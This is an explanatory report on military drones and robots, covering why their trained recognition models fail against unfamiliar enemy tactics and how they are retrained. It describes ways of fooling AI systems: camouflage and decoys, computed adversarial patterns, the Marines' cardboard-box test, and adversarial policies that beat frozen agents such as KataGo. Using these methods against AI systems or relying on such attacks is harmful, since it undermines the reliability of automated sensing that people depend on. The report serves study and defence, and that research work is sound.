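# Military robots and unfamiliar enemy tactics: why trained systems fail and how they are reprogrammed

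## What battlefield robots do on their own and how their behaviour is set

A battlefield robot is an uncrewed military vehicle, aircraft or weapon that does at least part of its task without moment-by-moment human control. Most of those in combat today are drones, and most of the evidence about them comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. People set a robot's behaviour before it leaves by writing rules, loading stored data or training a model on examples. If it meets something this preparation does not cover, it carries on as programmed, often badly, until someone changes the software.

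On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, the drone's software was meant to find the exact target by itself at the end of the flight, and its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, killing three people (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The developers had apparently prepared it much better to recognise a tank than to get past an obstacle to reach one. Nobody had put the building there as a defence, but an enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it deliberately.

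### What a robot may do alone, and who can stop it

The word "autonomous" covers several largely unrelated jobs. A robot may navigate, keeping its course and working out its position without a pilot. It may find and label objects using automatic target recognition, software that picks out things of military interest in sensor data, for instance by drawing a box round a shape in a video picture and labelling it "truck". It may follow a target that somebody has chosen, steering to keep it in view. Or it may select the target itself, choosing which of the objects in front of it to attack.

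Many systems perform one of these functions but not the next. The ordinary Molniya drone can follow a target without labelling it. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in April 2026, an operator locks the drone onto a target, and the software then tracks a moving, high-contrast patch in the camera picture and corrects the flight path. It does this without a category for "armoured vehicle". The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes a remotely controlled machine gun that detects and tracks people but has no automatic firing. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, from autumn 2025, a company representative said this was because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may be wearing the same uniform, and the software may fail to tell them apart.

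Engineers and lawyers also sort systems by how much control a person has while they operate. With a human "in the loop", the robot waits for a person to approve each action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene, either because the designers left out the radio or because the enemy has jammed it.

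A single robot can fit different labels at different points in a mission. A Molniya operator approves the target, so a human is in the loop. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone completes the attack and nobody can call it off. The main pressure towards this third type of control comes from electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of radio signals), because a robot that needs no signal can't be stopped by jamming. Errors are a reason to keep human approval. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, from March 2025, described it as "more like a safety measure", because object recognition had gone wrong in some cases.

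### Rules, stored threat data and trained models

Hand-written rules are the oldest way of setting behaviour. A programmer might specify that a drone should climb and fly home if the radio link drops, or that it must never release a weapon outside a given area. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the robot will do. But the rules cover only situations the programmer thought of, and a jammer that degrades the link without breaking it may never trigger the rule for a lost link. Reprogramming the robot means editing the code and loading the new version. Sometimes the edit is tiny. DevDroid's representative told the BBC that the company could enable automatic firing, but wanted more experience and feedback from ground forces first. An edit can also add a new function. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) reports that within months of the first jamming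 in Ukraine, operators of commercial Mavic quadcopters received firmware that let them change radio frequencies.

The radar-warning equipment on a military aircraft is the standard example of a system that uses stored threat data. It measures an incoming signal and compares the measurements with a library of known emitters, called the mission data file, to find the name of the threat and the response to it. If an enemy radar is missing from the file or has begun to transmit in a new way, the equipment may report an unknown signal or misidentify it, however good the receiver is. Specialists reprogram the equipment by adding or correcting entries in the file, usually without changing the rest of the software.

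Drones and missiles also carry reference images of the ground, which they compare with their camera views to work out where they are. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) notes. It has much the same limitation as the radar library, because it works only when the ground looks enough like the stored images.

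A trained model is different, because nobody writes down what a truck looks like. Developers collect images and people label them: truck, tank, nothing of interest. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, often millions of them. It starts out guessing. For each image a training program compares the guess with the human label, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the error shrinks, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, training looks for the numbers θ that make the average error

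(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ, θ) the model's guess, L the penalty for a wrong guess, and n the number of examples. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from August 2026, puts the popular version in a line: enough tank photographs, and the network learns to recognise tanks.

The formula averages error only over the examples the developers had. The range of situations in those examples is called the training distribution, and training aims only for low error within it. A truck photographed from above in summer may be well inside that range, while the same truck under snow or netting, or with painted stripes, which Russian crews have tried, may be outside it, or "out of distribution". The model may still label such a truck correctly, but nobody can tell from its average training error whether it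 will.

Developers normally freeze a model once they install it on a robot, meaning that θ stays fixed and the model only produces guesses. One reason is that training takes far more computing power and memory than running the finished model, and a small drone has little of either to spare. In flight, no one is available to supply the correct label, so the robot has no reliable error to learn from, and a one-way attack drone does not come back with its pictures. Even with better hardware, developers would probably still freeze models, because a model that changes itself is no longer the one that somebody checked, and an enemy could try to feed it misleading examples. On-board learning, in which a robot changes its own model, therefore remains an exception.

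Engineers reprogram a trained model by retraining it. They collect and label examples of what it got wrong, train it further, check the result, and load the updated model into the robots. CSIS judged that the makers of Russia's Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, had apparently done this with larger and better data sets. CSIS also described a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that automates the cycle from collecting images to reinstalling the model, with versions for airbases, headquarters and field units. According to industry observers, its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, was heading for bankruptcy by August 2025, so Mushtra-E is better evidence of what engineers think the problem is than of what Russian units have.

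A single robot can depend on all of this at once. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a programmed course towards the petrol station, stored terrain images to keep it on that course, and a trained model for the tanks. Anyone repairing a failure first has to find out which of these failed. Sometimes the fault lies elsewhere. Meduza noted in July 2026 that Russia's Yolka interceptor drone reportedly does worse when its crew launches it towards the sun. If glare has washed out the camera picture, new software may not help much.

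### How much autonomy is in use in late 2026

Battlefield robots do less on their own than headlines suggest, though more than they did a year ago. Their most common autonomous function is guidance in the last stretch of flight. In autumn 2025 the BBC described Ukrainian drones that lock onto a target and fly the final few hundred metres alone. On 24 August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, still reported large-scale use of machine vision only in this last stretch, after an operator has chosen the target. Such guidance is no longer limited to elite weapons. CSIS found basic functions of this kind on every mass-produced Molniya, and cited reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 alone, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches.

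Navigation without satellite signals is spreading to long-range weapons. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia had fitted its Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones with optical terrain matching (NV, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, 11 October 2026). The military analyst Oleh Katkov gave a similar account of the Geran-5, which he classed as a small cruise missile (24 Канал, *Орієнтуються без GPS і полюють на цивільних*, 3 December 2026).

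Some systems also flag objects for a person to look at, a use that gets less attention because it does not directly destroy anything. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC in autumn 2025 that software was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, identifying targets and placing them on a map. Mistakes at this stage mislead a human analyst before they can misdirect a weapon.

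Ground robots are common too. AP (2026), an interview from April, cites President Zelenskyy's figure of more than 20,000 missions by land drones over three months, including a successful attack without any human soldiers. Operators may well have steered those robots from a distance, so the figure is weak evidence of autonomy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that tightly integrated systems could secure front lines in three to five years, and that "100% autonomy" was not the aim.

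### Whether any system selects targets unaided

Informed people disagree about how much battlefield robots do on their own. In July 2026 Meduza wrote that every drone still required at least one human operator. A month later Frontliner stated flatly that two Russian systems, the V2U and the Geran-4, pick their own targets.

The case for the V2U, a small attack drone, is the better documented of the two. CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian specialists had found mobile-network modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but no modem or other external link in those from October and November. The drones also carried a computer able to run image-recognition software. This is good evidence that nobody could steer the later drones in flight, but weaker evidence that they selected their own targets, since a drone without a radio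 could also fly to a stored position and dive. In the most striking incident CSIS describes, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator may have been involved.

The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike is more direct. Three days before it, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of AI-enabled Molniyas over the city. According to Meduza's summary, the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the onboard computer was unencrypted, so experts could read its code. They said it showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian deaths. However, the experts'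 reading of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. New York Times reporters saw and photographed similar modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

It is unclear whether the Geran-4 can select targets unaided. Ukrainian military intelligence dates the introduction of this jet-powered drone to May 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia's New 'Geran-4' Jet Drone*. In June, Lenta.ru's *Названа особенность умных «Гераней-4»* (2026) relayed a Telegram channel's claim that the drone can pick out targets itself. Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones* (2026) says only that the add-on vision module keeps tracking a target already locked on after the operator loses contact. On 21 September, 24 Канал's *Новий "Шахед Сікер" розпізнає цілі за кілометри* (2026) went further and described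 a Geran-4 that recognises a target by camera from kilometres away. The last two accounts describe different functions, and both rely on Beskrestnov, so they are hardly independent.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "select". At Zaporizhzhia, a person chose the petrol station and, according to the Ukrainian account, the software chose the object within it. A Swedish drone that picked and struck its own target relied on a map drawn by a human, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026). Robots have probably selected objects in combat within places that people chose. The evidence that a robot has found a new place to attack on its own is much weaker and rests largely on the V2U incident. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported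 deaths by late August 2026.

The missing antenna matters as much for reprogramming as the answer to this dispute, because developers cannot send a correction to a drone that has no radio. The drone flies with the rules, images and model it had at launch, and developers can only make a fix in the next drone.

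## Why an unfamiliar tactic defeats a trained system

A drone with a frozen model depends on its camera's battlefield images resembling the images its developers used to train the model. An enemy can disrupt that resemblance by changing how things look to the camera or how they move in front of it, without touching the drone, its software or its radio link.

### What the model learns and what the enemy changes

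Training only lowers the average error, so a model may rely on any feature that predicts the label. If most trucks in the training images are on roads, the road becomes a useful clue, and if most are plain green, so does the colour. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as a spurious rule that holds within the training distribution but fails in the real world. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) says that networks tend to settle on simple clues such as colour, texture and background before features that are harder to learn, and cites evidence that a common type of image network relies more on local texture than on overall shape.

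An enemy can hide reliable clues as well as shortcuts. People also recognise a tank by its barrel, turret and tracks, and a few branches will hide those. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. The group, mostly from the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, trained a current detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both correct labels and accurately placed boxes. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

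Foliage and netting lowered the score most, to 54.1 and 60.4, because they break up the vehicle's outline and hide the edges that detectors rely on. Multispectral camouflage, which changes the surface texture but leaves the shape mostly unchanged, lowered it only to 75.4, though the pictures showed it on just four vehicle types. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground with the vehicle in plain view, so the main difficulty was telling vehicle types apart rather than noticing a vehicle. A drone looking down from a few hundred metres has a harder task, and these scores don't show how well it would perform.

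The information that camouflage hides explains only part of the detector's lost score. When Stein and colleagues added training pictures with black bars drawn across the vehicles, the score on the same camouflaged photographs rose to 62.6. Training pictures with realistic camouflage painted on by an image generator raised it to 69.9. The test photographs had not changed, so at least 13 of the 30 lost points came from the detector's lack of training on camouflaged vehicles.

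The mismatch between training and use can arise without any enemy. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors had to find people and vehicles but not name the type of vehicle, and even the best only approached an average precision of 30%. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air and worsened them at ground level. Small and half-hidden objects are hard for any detector, so unfamiliarity doesn't account for the whole shortfall, but the group concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

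### Misses, wrong labels and misplaced confidence

A detector gives every box it draws a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold the developers set. A truck with an altered appearance may therefore score below the threshold, so that the robot doesn't report it, or score above it under the wrong label.

High confidence in a wrong label sounds paradoxical, but the arithmetic allows it. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each label they know and convert these into confidences:

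pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's confidences add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and they depend only on the differences between its raw scores. With two labels and raw scores of 4 and 1, it is 95% confident in the first label, whether the object is a truck or something absent from the training data.

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration often fails in new surroundings, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains, and the detector can then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes the more dangerous error, in which models rely on spurious patterns and make overconfident wrong predictions.

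Missed objects may be the bigger problem for a detector with a fixed threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that readjusting a detector's confidence scores improved calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Better calibration helps a crew decide how far to trust the boxes on the screen, but it can't alert them to a truck the detector missed, because a missed object has no box and no confidence score.

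Larger models help somewhat. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough (2026)* cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models trained on more data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data. A cheap drone may not have the computing power to run such a model. Separate software can also try to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it also fails sometimes.

### Average error and worst-case error

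Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of situations the robot actually meets. With the same symbols as before, the expected error under each is

R_P(θ) = E[L(f(x, θ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

R_Q(θ) = E[L(f(x, θ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

where E means the average over all the situations in the distribution. Distribution shift is the case in which Q differs from P. Developers minimise an estimate of the first quantity and the robot's crew lives with the second, which may be much larger because, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out, nobody optimised the model for it.

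An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a detector finds 95% of ordinary trucks and 30% of repainted ones, and the enemy repaints 80% of his trucks. The share it finds is then

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43

or 43%. In the laboratory, where the test pictures still show ordinary trucks, the same detector still finds 95%. The crew also gets a skewed view of the enemy. Of every 43 trucks the detector finds, 24 are repainted, so repainted trucks make up 56% of what the crew sees and 80% of what is there.

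Snow changes Q too, but snow does not look for the detector's weak point. For an enemy who does, let A be the set of actions he can carry out with the paint, netting, time and knowledge he has, and let Q_a be the distribution that results from action a. The worst-case error is

R_worst(θ) = max R_{Q_a}(θ), over all a in A

Suppose the same detector finds 60% of trucks under netting and 50% of trucks at night. A tester who gives equal weight to ordinary, netted, night-time and repainted trucks will report an average of about 59%. An enemy who has learned which measure works best will repaint every truck, and the detector will find 30%. Crews can learn this without any mathematics by trying different measures and copying whoever survives, although they may struggle to tell whether a drone failed because of the measure or because of a fault.

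Developers can train a system against every enemy action they have thought of, so the result depends heavily on which actions they include. An unfamiliar tactic is one that was available to the enemy but missing from the developers' list. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) states that generalisation under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions about the test distribution.

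### The Squad X test

The best-known military demonstration comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its *Squad X* page describes a programme of sensors and autonomous systems meant to make an infantry squad more aware of its surroundings. One prototype was supposed to detect people approaching the squad in a city. Lieutenant Colonel Phil Root, the programme's manager (DARPA, 2019), later described a test of it to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

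Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from the book. Root thought people were harder to recognise than tanks because a tank looks the same when it moves, while a walking person looks different from a standing one. To supply the training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot. On the seventh day, Root turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023).

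Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, and Root recalled hearing them giggle the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and advanced behind the branches. Neither article describes what the other three did, but all eight reached the robot undetected. A human sentry would have seen through these tricks. According to Scharre, the robot failed because its developers had trained it to detect people walking, and none of the Marines was walking in the usual way.

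If the attempts had been independent, eight successes out of eight would imply, with 95% confidence, that such tricks work at least 69% of the time (0.69 multiplied by itself eight times is about 0.05). But four of the Marines moved in pairs, and counting each pair as one attempt leaves at most six attempts and lowers the bound to about 61%. A bigger problem is that neither article gives a detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot that day, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the tricks and how much from a poor detector.

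The Marines also had an unusual advantage, since they had watched the robot's training for six days. An enemy would have to learn the same things from captured equipment or by trial and error. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that this was an early prototype test, and that in the next experiment the team's detection ability exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. The system was also old. The spokesperson said the test was part of a programme that preceded the one DARPA was running in July 2019, so it probably took place before then. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

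The test is good evidence that people with no access to the code can find a gap in the training distribution within a day, using objects at hand, but it is poor evidence of how often current systems fail.

### Four kinds of countermeasure

The Marines practised concealment, which makes a robot miss a target or mistake it for something harmless. Examples include netting, the stripes Russian crews have painted on trucks, and the tyres they have laid on parked aircraft. Disguise is also a form of concealment. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes how Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked ships with uncrewed boats converted from fishing craft, some carrying dummies that made them look crewed. A camera system may detect such a boat clearly and still label it a fishing boat. Comparing the camera with radar does not reveal the disguise, because both sensors correctly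 detect a boat.

Decoys cause the opposite error. The robot reports a target that doesn't exist, and somebody wastes a weapon or an analyst's time on it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2022 study for the US research organisation RAND by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, says enough false alarms could force a crew to ignore the software altogether. But every decoy that people recognise becomes a training example, the study notes, whereas successful concealment leaves no such record.

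An enemy can also exploit a robot's predictable behaviour even when the robot sees everything correctly. Reifschneider simulated a harbour alarm that goes off when a boat labelled as a pleasure craft approaches a protected site unusually fast. It caught 94–95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, but 28 of 103 on one set of curved approaches, in which the boat nears the site more slowly than it travels. The curved route delays the attacker's arrival. Making the alarm more sensitive would cause more false alarms, and the alarm and a second check on speed together already flagged 12.3% of innocent pleasure-craft approaches. Human players have similarly beaten strong Go-playing programs by exploiting their predictable behaviour.

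The enemy can also degrade the sensors or the radio link. Smoke, glare and jamming hamper systems without a trained model too, but they do extra harm to a robot that has one. Jamming the link cuts off the person who might have noticed that the model had mislabeled an object, so a mistake that could have been corrected can lead to an attack on the wrong object.

The four kinds also need different repairs. New training examples can help against netting or decoys, but predictable behaviour may require a new rule, and jamming may require a different radio.

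### RAND's case that laboratory attacks rarely work in the field

Much of the academic literature on fooling AI studies adversarial attacks, which are more sophisticated than a cardboard box. The attacker uses the target model, or a substitute for it, to calculate a pattern that makes the model fail. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than the research implies.

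The attacks worked very well on a computer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cut this to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. They also designed patterns to fool three systems that detect vehicles in overhead pictures, and digital versions reduced detection to nearly zero. They then attached printed versions to a Jeep and laid others along its route through high desert. These distracted the detectors only while the drone filming them flew low, because above about 100 feet its camera could not capture the pattern clearly. They estimated that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance.

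The Jeep trial also showed that an unfamiliar scene can cause a wrong label by itself. Two of the detectors had learned from satellite pictures of towns, and one of these often labelled the Jeep a building when there was no pattern near it.

Crude changes also reduced accuracy more than a computed attack in RAND's experiment with sound. The software correctly identified the speaker in Mandarin recordings 82% of the time. A computed attack lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate, which lowers the audio quality, to 32%. The computed attack was at a slight disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to defeat transcription software.

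These results cast much less doubt on crude, unfamiliar disguises such as netting than on computed patterns. A computed pattern is a precise arrangement of colours that the camera has to resolve, and distance, angle, light and printing errors all disturb it. The attacker also needs the model or a good substitute. Netting changes large features of the object, which matter at any distance from which the detector could have recognised it, and the soldier who hangs it up doesn't need to know anything about the software. One of RAND's key findings is that ordinary techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

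One of RAND's reassuring calculations also doesn't apply to crude, unfamiliar tactics. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would still spot the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. When the tactic is crude and new, the errors are probably correlated. Somersaulting for 300 metres must take minutes, yet the Squad X robot never detected those two Marines.

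In a RAND simulation with radar images, small reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on examples with reflectors restored it to 56%. A crude trick may therefore work only until the defender collects examples of it and retrains the system, in which case its value to the enemy depends on how long that takes.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining several sensors, since a painted pattern won't fool a radar. As a warning, they cite a civilian crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car with laser, radar and camera sensors struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the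 car's path. A situation can be unfamiliar to several sensors at once, and a majority vote among them may then confirm the mistake.

### Tests of physical camouflage since 2025

Newer experiments mostly support RAND's view that computed patterns work less well outside the computer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares the same patterns on screen and on paper. Two older detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, had average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98 in objects without a pattern. Digital patterns lowered these to 0.55 and 0.77, but printed ones lowered them only to 0.88 and 0.93. *PBCAT* (2025) also describes digital success rates as typically higher than physical ones, and attributes the gap to printing errors and differences in lighting.

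Reifschneider tested computed patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats against current detectors, entirely on a computer. The patterns hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts when the attacker knew the detector's model or model family, and in 5–8% when the detector was a different type of model. In 420 attempts, no pattern made a detector relabel a hostile boat as a harmless one. Real paint and waves would probably lower the rates of hiding. Reifschneider considers physical disguise the more serious threat, but assumed it would fool the camera rather than measuring how often it does.

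*VFACamou* (2026) is the main evidence against RAND's conclusion. Its printed patterns, tested outdoors on people, still worked as pose, viewing angle and distance changed. In a comparison across eight detectors, the method's success rate ranged from 40% to 96%. RAND's conclusion may therefore be out of date for people filmed at fairly close range. An attack drone also ends its flight next to the target, unlike the surveillance aircraft RAND considered, and at that distance even a small pattern fills much of the picture.

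The physical evidence for vehicles is limited. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale Audi models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used 18-centimetre 3D-printed cars in front of projected photographs, and it had too few test images to calculate a reliable average precision.

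A computed pattern may also be easy to detect. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a detector to find ten published patterns overlaid on satellite images, and it scored 0.999 out of 1. But the test used the same ten patterns as the training, so the detector might have missed a new one. According to research cited in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), making a model robust to computed attacks also doesn't make it robust to distribution shift.

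None of these newer tests used a drone to film a full-size military vehicle with a computed pattern on it. RAND's test with a Jeep is still the closest. The clearest measured drop in performance on real military vehicles comes from Stein and colleagues' photographs of vehicles camouflaged with branches and netting.

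## Experiments in which unfamiliar play beats trained agents

The Squad X test ended after eight attempts, but in a game or a simulator researchers can play thousands of rounds against the same frozen program, count its losses, retrain it and attack again. They call the program an agent and its learned mapping from observations to actions a policy. Most agents in these experiments learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves and adjusting the model towards whatever won.

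### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested that expectation on agents controlling simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The agents had already trained for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

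Each pairing then played 1,000 games. The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent's position by fixing that input at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker, but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. The contorted blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner observed.

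Unfamiliar behavior alone did not beat the trained agents. Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so the attacker had to search for a posture that worked. The Marines in the Squad X test succeeded without any such search, which fits the suspicion that their opponent was just a poor detector. The attack also worked better against some trained agents than others. In simulated sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

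Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary one. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first had. But these blockers won by tripping the runner up, so retraining seems to have made the runner harder to confuse from a distance. Gleave and colleagues thought the defence was worth trying on a larger scale.

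### The attack on KataGo

Those robots were not especially good at their games, and better training might have removed the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, a board game, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a trained model with search, which means that it examines possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

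The attacker could run a copy of KataGo on any position but could not read the numbers inside the model. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

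The researchers trained a second attacker against this protected version. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Against unprotected KataGo with ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

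The attacker is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but people who understood it could exploit it without a computer, and they took the attack further than the attacking program could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the game records and then played the attack unaided. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

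### Why strong average play left a gap

In self-play, an agent's training distribution (P in the previous section) consists of the positions that its own style of play produces. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, an article about the follow-up research, KataGo's developer David Wu explained that ordinary fights between groups of stones come up often enough for the program to learn them, but rings are so rare that it sees too little data to judge them well. Self-play lowers the average error under P, but the attacker can steer the game towards a distribution Q in which rings are common.

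Rings also come in a vast number of varieties, differing in size, in how solidly the stones connect, in what the ring encloses and in which group will run out of space first. Wu thinks that what KataGo learns about ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings, and that an attacker settles on one or two of the many flaws without discovering the rest.

A win rate against good opponents can't reveal such flaws, because good opponents rarely play that way. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing the best move in every legal position). An agent can be superhuman and still be far from perfect.

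### What happened after retraining

From December 2022, KataGo's team started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the retrained program, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the retrained version. The attacker then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

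In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's team was already using, relied on a growing collection of positions. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round they retrained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker again. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. Wu had suspected that the original type contributed to the problem because it judges groups of stones by passing information between neighbouring points on the board.

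All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27% figure, which comes from the version of *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, a research organisation.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
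| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

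In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variants of the ring. To a person, the differences are subtle and no variant is much harder to defend against than the others. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but still hadn't learned the general idea. The transformer also failed, so the original type of network is probably not the cause, and self-play is the leading candidate.

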